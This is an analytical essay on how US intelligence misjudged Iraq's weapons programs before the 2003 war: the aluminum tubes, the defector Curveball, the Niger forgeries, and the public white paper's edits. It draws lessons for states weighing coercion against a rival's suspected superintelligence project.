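# The 2003 Iraq War and the Evidence Needed Before Coercing a Suspected AI Project

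## What was said about Iraq's weapons, and what was there?

The United States and its allies invaded Iraq on 19–20 March 2003 to remove Saddam Hussein's government. President George W. Bush's administration justified the invasion by saying Iraq had weapons of mass destruction (WMD), meaning nuclear, biological and chemical weapons, which the UN Security Council had forbidden it to keep. The Iraq Survey Group (ISG), the US-led team that searched the country afterwards, found no stockpiles and no active programs, only some munitions left over from before 1991.

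Twelve years earlier, in 1990, the US intelligence agencies had made the opposite mistake about Iraq, missing most of a nuclear weapons program that employed thousands of scientists. The memory of that false negative, in which they missed a danger that existed, contributed a good deal to the later false positive, in which they concluded that a danger existed when it did not.

The Iraq case now comes up in debates about AI because some strategists propose that states threaten to sabotage any rival project that looks close to superintelligence, meaning AI much better than people at nearly all mental tasks. The threat is meant to deter states from trying to dominate one another. A government that carried it out would be acting, as Washington did in 2003, on a largely secret estimate of what another country was building with equipment that also has ordinary uses.

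### The program that the agencies missed

In November 1990, a few months after Iraq seized Kuwait, US analysts judged that Iraq would probably not have a nuclear weapon until the late 1990s. They had detected no formal, coordinated program to build one. *Case Study* (2005) gives the fullest account of what they thought then and later. It is the Iraq chapter in the report of a commission that George W. Bush appointed to find out how the intelligence agencies had gone wrong. Former senator Charles Robb and judge Laurence Silberman led the commission.

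After the Gulf War of early 1991 drove Iraq out of Kuwait, the ceasefire required Iraq to admit inspectors. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that states keep civilian nuclear material out of weapons, already knew about part of the country's main nuclear centre. Iraq had declared two research reactors, a small fuel laboratory and a storage facility there, which together took up little more than a quarter of the site. According to the IAEA, the press had speculated about the rest for years, but there was no hard information.

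The inspectors uncovered a nuclear program of industrial scale. Davis and Kay (1992), in *Iraq's secret nuclear weapons program*, put its value at perhaps $5–10 billion over the decade from 1981, with an estimated 7,000 scientists and 20,000 workers. Iraq was trying several methods of enriching uranium at once. Enrichment raises the share of the kind of uranium that can sustain a chain reaction, and it largely determines how soon a country can have a bomb. The US agencies concluded afterwards that Iraq "had been much closer to a weapon than virtually anyone expected".

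According to Britain's Iraq Inquiry, Iraq's foreign minister wrote to the UN Secretary-General on 7 July 1991, after the first inspections, offering an account of what he called a "peaceful nuclear programme". Iraq took another four years to make a fuller disclosure.

### The inspections of the 1990s

Inspectors spent much of the decade dismantling the programs. The Federation of American Scientists (FAS) records that the IAEA demolished buildings and equipment at three enrichment sites and at two sites for developing and producing the weapon itself. UNSCOM, the UN commission responsible for chemical and biological weapons and missiles, had a harder job because much of the equipment and material it was looking for was dual-use, meaning that it had both a prohibited use and a civilian or conventional one. A fermenter, for instance, can grow vaccine or anthrax.

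In early 1995 UNSCOM confronted Iraqi officials with evidence that in 1988 Iraq had imported far more bacterial growth medium than its small biotechnology industry could have used. That August Hussein Kamil, Saddam's son-in-law and the head of the weapons programs, defected, and Iraq admitted that it had made biological weapons before the Gulf War. Before the war, the agencies had thought that Iraq might have up to 1,000 litres of biological agent. Iraq now declared 30,165 litres, along with 157 bombs and 25 missile warheads. The agencies had therefore underestimated Iraq's biological program in 1990 as well as its nuclear program.

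Yet Iraq had already done most of its disarming. The ISG later concluded that Iraq's nuclear weapons work ended in 1991. The first inspections were more intrusive than Saddam had expected, and from that summer he had his chemical and biological stocks destroyed with no inspectors present. The agencies were learning that Iraq could hide a huge program while it was destroying much of what it had hidden. According to the ISG, Saddam disarmed because he wanted relief from UN sanctions. Coercion means using pressure of any kind, from trade restrictions to sabotage and military force, to make another state or firm stop or change something. In Iraq it had achieved a large part of its aim, but no outside government knew.

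The inspectors left in December 1998, after Saddam had stopped them from doing their work, and did not return for four years. At first the intelligence agencies openly acknowledged how little they knew. They estimated that Iraq would need five to seven years to produce enough material for a bomb, but had conceded in 1997 that they could not tell whether the starting point was "in the past or future". At the end of 2000 they still saw no major step towards reviving the nuclear program, and through 2001 they had no evidence of large-scale chemical production. They changed their assessment because of a small amount of new intelligence: a purchase of aluminum tubes, claims by a defector code-named Curveball and, with less weight, a supposed uranium deal with Niger.

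### The estimate, the speech and the invasion

In September 2002, while Congress was debating military action, members of the Senate Intelligence Committee asked for a National Intelligence Estimate (NIE), the US intelligence agencies' joint written judgement on a question, with dissents recorded. The agencies had never produced an NIE devoted to Iraq's weapons of mass destruction, as the committee noted in *The Rapid Production of the October 2002 National Intelligence Estimate*. They delivered this one the next month, titled *Iraq's Continuing Programs for Weapons of Mass Destruction* (2002).

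The agencies attached confidence levels of low, moderate or high to their main judgements. A confidence level describes how well supported a judgement is, not how probable the event is. In the nuclear forecast, "likely" described the probability that Iraq would have a weapon by 2007 to 2009, while "moderate confidence" described the strength of the agencies' grounds for that view. They had high confidence that Iraq already possessed chemical and biological weapons. They had low confidence in their ability to assess when Saddam would use such weapons, or whether he would share them with al-Qaeda in desperation. Confidence in the nuclear judgements varied, since the high-confidence list also included a broader statement that Iraq was continuing its nuclear program along with the others.

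On 8 November 2002 the Security Council unanimously adopted Resolution 1441, which gave Iraq a last chance to disarm or face "serious consequences". According to the IAEA, inspections resumed on 27 November, with a new UN commission, UNMOVIC, covering chemical and biological weapons and missiles. On 7 December Iraq handed over a declaration of about 12,200 pages, which the head of UNMOVIC, Hans Blix, found contained almost no new evidence.

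Colin Powell made the best-known public case for the American view on 5 February 2003. In *U.S. Secretary of State Colin Powell Addresses the U.N. Security Council* (Powell, 2003), he said that Iraq had at least seven mobile factories for biological agent and a stockpile of 100 to 500 tons of chemical agent, and was still trying to acquire the means to enrich uranium. When the agencies gave this tonnage in the NIE, they admitted having "little specific information" on the stockpile. Powell called it a conservative estimate and described his material as "facts and conclusions based on solid intelligence". He also used the 1991 inspections as a reason to distrust any new failure to find weapons. Inspectors that year had at first found nothing, he reminded the Council, yet Iraq could have had a nuclear bomb by 1993, years earlier than most worst-case assessments had predicted.

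The invasion followed six weeks later. It was a preventive use of force, against a threat that might arise later. Pre-emptive force is used against an imminent attack, and the agencies had not described one. They believed that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons, but estimated that it would need several years to build a nuclear weapon unless it got fissile material from abroad. They also thought that Iraq was refraining from terrorist attacks on the United States for the time being, because it feared giving the Americans a stronger cause for war.

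### Weapon by weapon

The ISG had over 1,200 British and American experts and, according to the Acronym Institute, unlimited access to occupied Iraq. Its first head was David Kay, co-author of the 1992 account of the program the agencies had missed. Charles Duelfer succeeded him and reported in September 2004. The table, drawn from the Robb–Silberman commission's *Case Study*, compares the judgements of October 2002 with the ISG's findings.

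| Subject | What the US agencies judged in October 2002 | What the ISG found |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear | Most agencies: Iraq was rebuilding its program and would probably have a weapon within the decade (moderate confidence) | Iraq had not tried to rebuild after 1991, and its ability to do so had decayed |
| Biological | Iraq had weapons, and mobile plants for making more, in a program mostly larger than before the Gulf War (high confidence that it had weapons and an active program) | Iraq destroyed its weapons, and probably its bulk agent, in 1991 and 1992; no evidence of mobile plants |
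| Chemical | Iraq had weapons (high confidence), had restarted production, and probably held at least 100 metric tons of agent, possibly 500 | Iraq destroyed its undeclared stock in 1991; no credible sign of production after that |
| Drones | Most agencies: small drones probably intended to deliver biological agent, and able to threaten the United States if brought close | Drones for reconnaissance and electronic warfare; no evidence of a plan or a device for spreading agent |
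| Missile range | Iraq was deploying missiles that flew beyond the UN limit of 150 km | Correct |
| Scud missiles | Gaps in Iraq's accounts suggested a hidden force of up to a few dozen | None after 1991 |

The Arms Control Association's *Commission Slams WMD Intelligence* reported that the commission told Bush the agencies had been "dead wrong in almost all of [their] pre-war judgments". The agencies made different kinds of errors. Analysts inferred the range, which went up to 500 metric tons, without relying on anyone who had seen that much. They based it on discrepancies in Iraq's old declarations, on what Iraq could have made with missing ingredients, and, at the top end, on the size of its stockpile before the Gulf War.

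The agencies relied too heavily on dual-use industry as evidence of weapons programs. They read Iraq's growing chlorine capacity as a sign of weapons work because they believed UN-permitted imports already met civilian needs. The ISG later found a nationwide chlorine shortage and plants with corroded condensers that could produce only chlorine in water. Someone at the plants could in principle have seen this earlier, but the agencies had nobody there.

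Iraq did have drones that could have carried biological agent, but the agencies were wrong about their purpose. An Iraqi buyer had tried to obtain mapping software that covered the United States, and on 7 October 2002 Bush told an audience in Cincinnati that Iraq was exploring ways to use drones against American targets. Iraqi officials later told the ISG that the software had come in a package with the autopilots they wanted. One military official said Iraq had lost many generals on helicopter reconnaissance flights during its war with Iran, so the army wanted an unmanned aircraft. The director of Air Force intelligence had dissented about the drones' purpose before the war, arguing that the new drone's small size suggested reconnaissance.

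The agencies were right that Iraq was breaking the limit on missile range, though they got some details wrong. They thought one variant of the al-Samoud missile might reach 300 km, but it fell well short because its engine was weaker than they supposed. The commission suggested, plausibly, that the agencies did better on missiles because technical means can answer certain questions about them from outside a closed country, while the purpose of a drone or a chemical plant depends on what people inside intend.

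The ISG concluded that Saddam never gave up his intention to resume chemical weapons work once sanctions ended, and that he remained interested in a nuclear program. It could not account for hundreds of chemical munitions made before 1991. Duelfer told the Senate that he could not yet say definitively whether Iraq had moved any material abroad before the war, though in his judgement, as RFE/RL reported, "retained stocks do not exist". The CIA's final account of the search in April 2005, which Kerr described in *Final Iraq Report Downplays Brain Drain*, still supported the main findings. The agencies were therefore wrong about the weapons and the active programs, but much closer to the truth about Saddam's ambitions. An ambition to resume work after sanctions is a different threat from a stockpile ready for use.

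### What the war cost

The political scientist Neta Crawford, a co-founder of Brown University's Costs of War project, estimated in *Blood and Treasure* (2023) that fighting from 2003 to 2023 killed between 550,000 and 580,000 people in Iraq and Syria. She wrote that several times as many may have died from indirect causes such as preventable disease. In 2023, more than 7 million people from the two countries were refugees, and nearly 8 million more were displaced within them. She put the cost to the US budget at $2.89 trillion, with about $1.79 trillion already spent and the rest for veterans' care through 2050.

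These totals exceed the losses caused by the intelligence error alone. They include the later war against Islamic State, and the project's chart of direct deaths, *Human Cost of Post-9/11 Wars*, includes Syria from September 2014. No one can show that Bush would have kept the peace if the agencies had been right about Iraq. But the claim about weapons was the public justification for starting the war, and even a modest share of Crawford's figures is a very large loss from a false positive. The false negative of 1990 did not lead to comparable losses, because the Gulf War, which the United States and its allies fought over Kuwait, wrecked much of the nuclear program before it could produce a bomb.

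## How did thin evidence become a confident judgement?

The October 2002 estimate relied mainly on the aluminum tubes for its claim that Iraq was rebuilding its nuclear program, and on the defector Curveball for its claim that Iraq was making biological agent in mobile plants. The supposed uranium deal with Niger reached the president's State of the Union address in January 2003. Before the invasion, someone in the US government or an allied intelligence service had noticed serious weaknesses in each of these pieces of evidence.

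### The aluminum tubes

In 2000 Iraq's military procurement organisation wanted 60,000 aluminum tubes for the combustion chambers of a small artillery rocket. It hired a Baghdad trader, who went to a trading company in Jordan. That company found an Australian supplier with links to a factory in China. In *Iraq's Aluminum Tubes* (2003), David Albright, a physicist who heads a research institute on nuclear proliferation, pieced the purchase together from interviews with the middlemen. The Australian supplier, Garry Cordukes, told him that his company had found the request on an aluminum industry website and negotiated by ordinary telephone, e-mail and fax.

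The tubes were to be made of 7075-T6, a very strong aluminium alloy, and to measure 81 mm across and 900 mm long, with walls 3.3 mm thick. UN rules barred Iraq from importing tubing that strong outside UN channels, whatever it was for. Iraq therefore had a reason to hide the purchase even if the tubes were for rockets, so its use of middlemen was weak evidence of a nuclear purpose.

US intelligence learned of the order for the tubes in early 2001. Cordukes said he had heard from officials at the factory that Washington was prepared to use military force to stop the first shipment. If that was true, the United States was willing to use force over an interpretation of the tubes' purpose that its own centrifuge specialists soon disputed. About 2,000 tubes left Hong Kong in May, and Jordan seized them.

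A gas centrifuge enriches uranium by spinning uranium gas in a fast rotor, so that the heavier atoms drift towards the wall. The rotor has to be a light, very strong tube. CIA analysts thought these tubes met that description, and that a rocket would not need such fine manufacturing tolerances or justify the price. They also thought the tubes resembled those in two old centrifuge designs, named after their inventors, Zippe and Beams. Neither design was close to the best available, but the CIA argued that Iraq would build what it could, and that machines with aluminum rotors were the only kind it had built without much foreign help. A contractor spun one of the tubes at 60,000 revolutions per minute, and the agencies cited the result in the estimate as a rough sign that the tubes would work.

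The CIA relied on the National Ground Intelligence Center, the Army's specialists in conventional weapons, to assess whether the tubes were for rockets. The center judged this "highly unlikely" because the walls were too thick and the tolerances too fine. Its judgement made the CIA's analysts more confident in their own view.

The Army analysts had made the elementary mistake of comparing the tubes with American rockets instead of Iraq's own, as Levi's *Technical Difficulties* (2004) pointed out. Iraq already had an 81 mm rocket, the Nasser 81, copied from the Italian Medusa. It had told the IAEA in 1996 that it used 7075-T6 aluminum for this rocket, and the new tubes had exactly the same dimensions, including wall thickness. The Department of Energy, which employs the government's centrifuge experts, had circulated those dimensions in August 2001, but according to the Robb–Silberman commission's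 *Case Study*, the two main Army rocket analysts said they had not known them. When the tubes didn't match the American rockets, the analysts concluded that Iraq intended them for something more sophisticated.

Energy's experts also thought the tubes would make poor centrifuges. Tests at Oak Ridge National Laboratory showed that tubes this narrow could enrich uranium, but only inefficiently. A prototype with carbon-fibre rotors, which Iraq had built before the Gulf War, could do four to five times as much enrichment per machine. Iraq would have needed 10,000 to 14,000 of the aluminum machines to enrich enough uranium for one bomb a year. The tubes it was seeking would have made 100,000 to 150,000 machines, and Energy noted that no country trying to acquire the bomb had ever run so many.

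The comparison with old designs was also weak. Zippe's rotors had walls roughly 1 mm thick, but the Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA) gave the figure as 2.8 mm, and the estimate repeated the error. The Beams design did have thick walls, but Beams had never got it past a pilot plant. Levi complained that the agencies had matched the tubes' diameter to one design and their length and thickness to the other, which proved nothing about either.

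The tubes' fine tolerances were puzzling on any theory. The Department of Energy pointed out that they were looser than those Iraq had previously used for centrifuges, and that Iraq would have had to re-machine the tubes to make rotors, wasting the precision it had paid for. But inexperienced engineers who copy a foreign weapon often specify more precision than they need. The agencies treated the price, up to $17.50 per tube, as a sign of high priority, but an American manufacturer had quoted Energy $19.27 for a less exact version.

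Every agency, Energy included, agreed that Iraq could turn the tubes into centrifuge rotors. When the CIA briefed senior officials, it reported that the agencies disagreed about the tubes' likely use, but it also stressed that they all agreed this use was possible. Many analysts at the CIA and the DIA came to treat that agreement as the evidence they had been looking for. In the October estimate, most agencies called the tubes "compelling evidence" that Iraq was rebuilding its program. Energy and the State Department's intelligence bureau dissented on the tubes, but only the bureau also dissented on the program as a whole.

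Analysts needed to ask whether Iraq was more likely to order exactly these tubes if it wanted centrifuges or if it wanted rockets. Asking whether the tubes "could be used" in centrifuges was the wrong test, because a dual-use item passes it by definition. Zlotnick, a former CIA analyst, had long before described how to use such comparisons to update a belief in *Bayes' Theorem for Intelligence Analysis*. Under his rule, an analyst multiplies the odds on a hypothesis before the new evidence by how much more likely that evidence is under the hypothesis than under its rival.

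Suppose, with invented numbers, that an analyst starts out thinking the tubes are equally likely to be for centrifuges or rockets. He then learns something that is twice as likely if they are for rockets. The probability that they are for centrifuges falls from 50% to 33%. An exact match with a rocket that Iraq had declared years earlier was surely stronger evidence than that. If the match were ten times as likely with rockets, the probability would fall from 50% to 9%. An analyst who asks only whether the tubes could work in a centrifuge never makes this comparison and stays at 50%.

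Iraq said that the tubes were for rockets. A government hiding centrifuges would have said the same thing, so the statement should have barely changed the odds. But the CIA and the Army's analysts counted it as evidence for centrifuges. The Army centre called it "a poorly disguised cover story" and reasoned that Iraq was offering the story because it knew its nuclear plan had been exposed. That inference works only if Iraq was more likely to say "rockets" if the tubes were for centrifuges than if they really were for rockets. The commission concluded that the centrifuge theory had become almost impossible to disprove.

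The CIA's certainty also led it to pass up chances to test its judgement. In early September 2002 a CIA officer suggested getting the specifications of the Medusa rocket, but the agency refused because it had already judged that the tubes were for centrifuges. It also kept the Department of Energy out of one analysis of the tubes. The CIA's centrifuge expert later told the Senate Intelligence Committee, as quoted by Levi, "We were trying to prove some things that we wanted to prove".

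The procedure for writing an estimate did not correct any of this. Albright says that roughly ten agencies had one vote each, and that those that knew nothing about centrifuges far outnumbered those that did. The National Security Agency, which intercepts communications, and the agency that analyses satellite pictures both sided with the CIA on what was largely an engineering question. A standing government committee of nuclear specialists could have evaluated the tubes, but an official told Albright that it never did.

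The rocket explanation left some questions open. After the invasion, the ISG found that Iraq had been accepting lower-quality, locally made tubes for the same rocket while still trying to buy precise ones abroad. It attributed this largely to bureaucratic inefficiency and to engineers who feared their superiors and tightened the specifications to look effective. But it also found that Iraq was using 500 tons of wider aluminum shafts it already owned in its rocket work, although they would have suited centrifuges better than the tubes. According to the Arms Control Association's *Iraq Intelligence Failures*, the Senate committee concluded in 2004 that the information available before the war had pointed to rockets. The IAEA had said the same before the invasion.

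### Curveball

Curveball was an Iraqi chemical engineer seeking asylum. German intelligence questioned him but would not give the Americans direct access to him. It passed summaries of what he said to the part of the DIA that handles human sources, which sent out almost 100 reports from him between January 2000 and September 2001. He described several mobile plants for making biological agents and said one had been running since 1997.

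Nobody on the American side properly checked who the source was. The DIA's officials told the commission that they were only a "conduit" and that judging a source was the analysts' job. The analysts thought his story was technically plausible and consistent with what they knew, but they could not tell from their desks whether he had ever worked on the program he described. Checking that was the job of intelligence collectors, including the DIA's.

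The agencies' wording became more confident anyway. In December 2000 they wrote that a single credible source suggested Iraq had produced biological agents, but that they could not confirm it. By October 2001 the CIA's weapons analysts judged that Iraq "continues to produce" at least three such agents. In September 2002 George Tenet, the director of central intelligence, told senators "we know" that Iraq had developed mobile production. Earlier estimates had said that Iraq could have biological weapons, but in October 2002 the agencies wrote, with high confidence, that it "has" them.

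By then the agencies were citing three more sources on the mobile plants, each with a single report. One of the three recanted in October 2003. Another had come from the Iraqi National Congress, an exile group that wanted Saddam overthrown, and the DIA had labelled him a fabricator in May 2002. But it did not recall his report, which reappeared in intelligence papers that July and then in the estimate. The agencies told readers of the estimate that the judgement came from "multiple sensitive sources", although it came overwhelmingly from Curveball.

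Mistaking one source for several can make an analyst much too confident. Suppose the analyst again starts at even odds and receives three reports that each favour a claim by 3 to 1 (these numbers are also illustrative). If the reports are independent, the analyst can multiply the ratios, which gives odds of 27 to 1, or 96%. If all three repeat the same source, only one counts, which gives 75%. If that source invented the story for reasons of his own, the reports provide no evidence and the analyst should return to 50%.

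Warnings about Curveball had begun early. In May 2000 a Defense Department officer working at the CIA met him once, for a medical check on his claim to have been present at a biological accident. The officer noticed that he had a hangover and spoke excellent English, although the Germans had said he spoke none. In early 2001 the Germans reported he was "out of control" and that they could not find him. In April 2002 another allied service said it was inclined to believe much of his reporting, but that some of his behaviour was typical of fabricators.

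Satellite pictures from 2001 also showed a wall across the route that his mobile plants supposedly took in and out of one site. Analysts set the pictures aside, speculating that the wall might be a temporary structure put up to deceive the satellites. Zlotnick had described the general problem, which is that an analyst's opinion of a report's accuracy depends partly on what he already believes about the question.

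The sharpest warning came at about the time the estimate went to press. The head of the CIA division that dealt with the German service asked the service's representative for access to Curveball. By the division chief's account, the representative said that Curveball was crazy and might be a fabricator, and that the German service would deny this if asked officially. The division chief passed the remarks on but thought them "no big deal", not realising how little other evidence the agencies had.

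On 19 December 2002 one of his subordinates told a meeting at the CIA that the agency should not rely on Curveball. She argued that he could have learned some of what he knew from public sources, and that the supposed corroboration showed only that he had been to a certain place. A biological weapons analyst argued just as strongly that Curveball's reporting was detailed, accurate and confirmed by another source. The official who had called the meeting considered the analyst the expert on the case and played down the doubts in his written summary.

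On 27 January 2003, CIA officers in the country concerned cabled that nobody had been able to verify Curveball's information. They advised that using it on such an important topic should take "the most serious consideration". Colin Powell presented the information to the Security Council nine days later.

Participants disagree about how far up the doubts went. The division chief said he had warned the CIA's deputy director, John McLaughlin, in person, and had mentioned the problem to Tenet by telephone the night before the speech. McLaughlin did not remember the meeting, and Tenet said Curveball had not come up. The commission was confident that McLaughlin had heard of the doubts in some form, though perhaps not in detail. It found no evidence that anyone told Powell, who had spent days at CIA headquarters trying to remove doubtful material. A DIA official who knew about the fabricator from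 the exile group attended two of the meetings on the speech, but did not speak up because he did not realise the speech used that man's report.

Once investigators could check Curveball's story in Iraq, they found evidence that contradicted it. He had been fired in 1995, the year he said the mobile program began. Travel records showed that he was abroad during the 1998 accident he claimed to have witnessed. The CIA finally questioned him in March 2004. He could not explain the wall, and the agency recalled his reports that May. It suspected that he had lied to get permanent asylum.

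### The Niger papers

In late 2001 and early 2002 an allied intelligence service gave the CIA three reports about a sale of yellowcake, or concentrated uranium ore, from Niger to Iraq. One contained what it called the "verbatim text" of a July 2000 agreement for 500 tons. Vice President Dick Cheney asked for more information, and the CIA sent a retired ambassador, Joseph Wilson, to Niger. A former prime minister told Wilson he knew of no such contract. He also said that an Iraqi delegation had come to him in 1999 to talk about "expanding commercial relations", which he took to mean uranium, and that he had let the subject drop because of the sanctions. People could cite the trip whether they believed the reports of a sale or doubted them.

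An Italian journalist gave the documents themselves to the US embassy in Rome on 9 October 2002. That month the State Department's intelligence bureau warned the other agencies that it seriously doubted the documents were genuine. The CIA's analysts did not get copies for several months and kept repeating the claim. In mid-January 2003 the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the country's top military officer, asked what evidence there was, apart from the tubes, of a nuclear program. The CIA cited Iraqi attempts to buy uranium in Africa in reply and did not mention the doubts. Bush used the claim in his address on 28 January, attributing it to the British government.

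The IAEA saw that the papers were poor forgeries as soon as it received them. They had wrong official titles and misspelled words, and one mentioned a meeting on "Wednesday, July 7, 2000", which was a Friday. The CIA then worked out that its three original reports were based on the same forgeries, and it recalled the reports in April 2003. The ISG found no sign that Iraq had sought uranium abroad after 1991. It did find a record that a Ugandan businessman had offered uranium to the Iraqi embassy in Nairobi in 2001, and that the embassy had declined because of the sanctions.

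The forgeries had little influence on the estimate, and the agencies left uranium out of its key judgements. The exception was the Department of Energy, which had rejected the tubes as evidence but relied partly on the reports about African uranium to conclude that Iraq was rebuilding its nuclear program.

### From hypothesis to presumption

The commission did not blame the agencies for suspecting Iraq. Saddam had used chemical weapons, had successfully hidden programs, and had never fully accounted for his old stocks, so it was reasonable to start from the hypothesis that he still had some. In *Case Study* the commission objected that this hypothesis hardened into a presumption, and that analysts then fitted the evidence to it. The commission found no sign that political pressure had changed the analysts' judgements, but that finding does not cover how politicians used those judgements.

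Once analysts presumed that Iraq had weapons, they reversed the burden of proof by requiring evidence that it did not. US policy required Iraq to show that it had disarmed. A government can reasonably demand that of a state under UN disarmament orders, but the demand does not make the weapons any more likely to exist, and the commission thought analysts should have kept to a more neutral rule. Analysts also set a very high standard of proof. The CIA's nuclear analysts said they could not imagine concluding that Iraq was not rebuilding its nuclear program unless a very well-placed, reliable source had told them so. They had no such source in Iraq and little prospect of getting one.

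Several people told US intelligence before the war that Iraq had no such weapons. One of them explained that Iraq would never admit it, because that would be suicidal in the Middle East. The ISG later reached a similar conclusion about Saddam, who wanted sanctions lifted but also wanted to look strong. Intelligence officers tended to dismiss such reports as disinformation, and sometimes did not follow them up. They had been fooled in 1991 and did not want to be fooled again. They were right not to be much reassured by the lack of evidence, since a government that hides things well leaves few traces. But they also treated missing or contrary evidence as a sign that Iraq was hiding something.

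Part of the judgement about Iraq's chemical weapons came from a misreading of satellite images. US satellites more than doubled their coverage of suspected Iraqi weapons sites between 2001 and 2002, taking in ammunition depots that they had not regularly photographed before. Analysts did not know how much the coverage had grown, so they took the extra trucks and movement they saw for an increase in activity, and judged that Iraq had added much of its chemical stockpile in the past year. A review after the war found that the movements were probably routine work with conventional munitions.

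The commission used the word "layering" for building one judgement on another without carrying the uncertainty forward. A senior chemical weapons analyst told it that he and his colleagues had been "drifting" towards the view that Iraq did not have much of a chemical program. Curveball's invented reports of biological weapons changed their minds, because they reasoned that a country hiding biological weapons was probably hiding chemical ones too.

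Agreement among allies was weaker evidence than it seemed, because Western services exchanged reports without identifying their sources. Several services could therefore rely on the same person and appear to confirm one another. The president's daily intelligence brief had a similar effect in Washington, where a run of short articles on one subject felt like mounting evidence even when they all came from a single source.

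Officials who read the estimate had little chance of seeing how thin the evidence was. The agencies admitted that they knew less about Iraq's nuclear program than they had before the Gulf War, but only on page 13, after stating twice that Iraq was rebuilding it. They called Curveball "credible", apparently meaning that his account was technically plausible, but an ordinary reader would have thought he was reliable. Some analysts had also leaned towards the worst case because they knew that American troops might soon face whatever Iraq had. Leaning that way is defensible when preparing an army but is a poor basis for deciding whether to go to war, and the agencies did not tell readers that analysts had done it.

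### Would better analysis have given a different answer?

Robert Jervis, a political scientist at Columbia University, thought the inquiries overstated what better analysis could have achieved. The CIA had hired him to help it understand the failure, according to the Wall Street Journal's *The Slippery Nature of Secrets*, a review of his 2010 book *Why Intelligence Fails*. Jervis accepted that the analysts had been far too certain and had not tested their assumptions. But he argued that, given Saddam's record and behaviour, it was more plausible that he had weapons than that he had secretly destroyed them and kept acting as if he still had them. In Jervis's view, better analysts would have reached the same conclusion with less confidence.

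Jervis also thought that hindsight distorted the criticism. In *The mother of all post-mortems* (Jervis, 2017), he wrote that if Saddam had turned out to have active programs, few people would have noticed or cared that the agencies had been overconfident. In *Uncertainty and WMD* (Levi, 2004), the physicist Michael Levi argued that even perfect intelligence would not have made it obvious whether to go to war.

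The commission conceded that only a handful of Saddam's advisers knew about some of his decisions to disarm, and that doubts would have remained even if the CIA had recruited one of them. It faulted the agencies for never asking whether sanctions and politics might have led Saddam to give up his weapons, but admitted that asking would probably not have changed their minds. It still insisted that the agencies should have been "less wrong" and more candid about what they did not know.

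We can test the two views by looking at what the agencies believed before the bad evidence arrived. In the late 1990s they had the same history and the same suspicions, but at the end of 2000 they still saw no firm evidence that Iraq had restarted any nuclear weapons work. Their assessment changed because they misread the tubes, an error that the government's own experts identified at the time. The State Department's bureau, which accepted those experts' view, saw "at most, a limited Iraqi nuclear reconstitution effort" in 2002. So sound work could well have produced a different conclusion on the nuclear question, as the commission implied.

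The Department of Energy was right about the tubes but still concluded that Iraq was rebuilding its nuclear programme. This conclusion gives Jervis little support, because it is poor evidence of where careful analysis would have led. The department's other evidence was very weak, and its analyst at the meetings on the estimate, who denied any political pressure, later conceded that the department had not wanted to say before a war that Iraq was not rebuilding.

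Jervis has the stronger argument on biological weapons. In 1999, before Curveball, the agencies already thought that Iraq was "probably" continuing to develop and produce biological agents. Without Curveball, they would most likely have kept saying "probably", which would still have been wrong but much weaker than saying with high confidence that Iraq "has" biological weapons. The chemical case is somewhere in between. Analysts had strong reasons to suspect leftover stocks, but those who were starting to think the program was smaller might have kept moving towards that view if Curveball had not appeared.

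Criticism of the judgement about the aluminium tubes is less open to the charge of hindsight than criticism of the other judgements, because the Department of Energy had raised its main objections to the centrifuge theory by August 2001, before anyone knew what would be found in Iraq after the war. The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's *Report on the U.S. Intelligence Community's Prewar Intelligence Assessments on Iraq* (2004) accepts that skilful analysis can be completely wrong and careless analysis completely right. The committee's staff therefore tried as far as possible to ignore the post-war findings until they had finished with the pre-war material.

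Analysts' confidence about Iraq also affected what they bothered to find out, whereas Jervis's argument treats confidence as something analysts attach to a conclusion once they have reached it. The CIA turned down the Medusa specifications because it was already sure about the tubes, and its analysts explained away the wall because they already believed Curveball. Less certain analysts would have had more reason to look, and on the tubes the answer was easy to get. Jervis was puzzled that neither the American nor the British agencies reconsidered in the last month before the war, when inspectors were back in Iraq and finding no weapons programs. He guessed that by the end of 2002 American intelligence officers knew the war was coming whatever they wrote, and had stopped doing serious work on the question.

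## What did secrecy keep from legislators, allies and the public?

On 4 October 2002, three days after the intelligence agencies finished the secret estimate, the CIA published an unclassified white paper, *Iraq's Weapons of Mass Destruction Programs*. The Senate voted on the war a week later. For the public and for members of Congress who never opened the estimate, the white paper was the fullest account of what the agencies thought.

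Work on the white paper had begun before anyone asked for an estimate. According to the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence, a group of senior officials from the White House, the Pentagon and other departments requested the paper in May. In September Senator Richard Durbin asked for a public summary of the coming estimate, and intelligence officials decided that the white paper could also meet his request. They declassified the estimate's key judgements to use as the paper's new summary, but removed much of the wording that showed how sure the agencies were and who disagreed.

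| Subject | Secret estimate | Public white paper |
|---|---|---|
| Biological agents | "We judge" that Iraq has some | Stated as fact, with "potentially against the U.S. Homeland" added |
| Chemical stockpile | "Little specific information"; probably 100 to 500 metric tons | Probably "a few hundred metric tons" |
| Aluminum tubes | The Department of Energy thinks they are probably not for the nuclear program | "Some" specialists think they are probably for conventional weapons |
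| Drones | Air Force intelligence disagrees that their main purpose is to deliver chemical or biological agent | "Most analysts" think one type is probably for biological agent |
| When Saddam would use his weapons | Low confidence; he would probably try to attack the United States if he feared for his regime | Left out |

### What the white paper left out

Jessica Mathews and Jeff Miller compared the two texts in *A Tale of Two Intelligence Estimates* (Carnegie Endowment, 2004). They counted five key findings that no longer included the words "we judge" or "we assess", so opinions read as facts.

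The white paper's new wording on the tubes hid how divided the agencies were. The four agencies that weighed every kind of intelligence had split evenly, with the Department of Energy and the State Department's intelligence bureau dissenting from the CIA and the DIA. The white paper could refer to "most" specialists only because two agencies that mainly collect intelligence had sided with the CIA. Its readers also had no way of knowing that the doubters included the government's own centrifuge experts.

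The missing passages on Saddam's intentions bore more directly on the decision to go to war. The agencies thought he was holding back from attacking the United States but would probably try if he believed an invasion was about to end his rule. If so, a war might provoke the kind of attack its supporters feared. Instead of this assessment, the public saw only the added phrase about the US homeland. A committee aide said in the Los Angeles Times' *Key Revisions Were Made to CIA Document* that neither George Tenet nor the official who oversaw the estimate could explain who had added it.

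Nearly all the changes made the danger sound greater, and Senator Jay Rockefeller, the committee's vice-chairman, complained that they "broke all in one direction". Mathews and Miller also found that some cuts, such as removing the 500-ton figure and a claim that Iraq had probably developed genetically engineered agents, made the public version milder. This mixture fits hurried editing by people who were sure of the conclusion at least as well as it fits a plan to deceive. The committee concluded that the changes misrepresented the agencies' judgements to the public.

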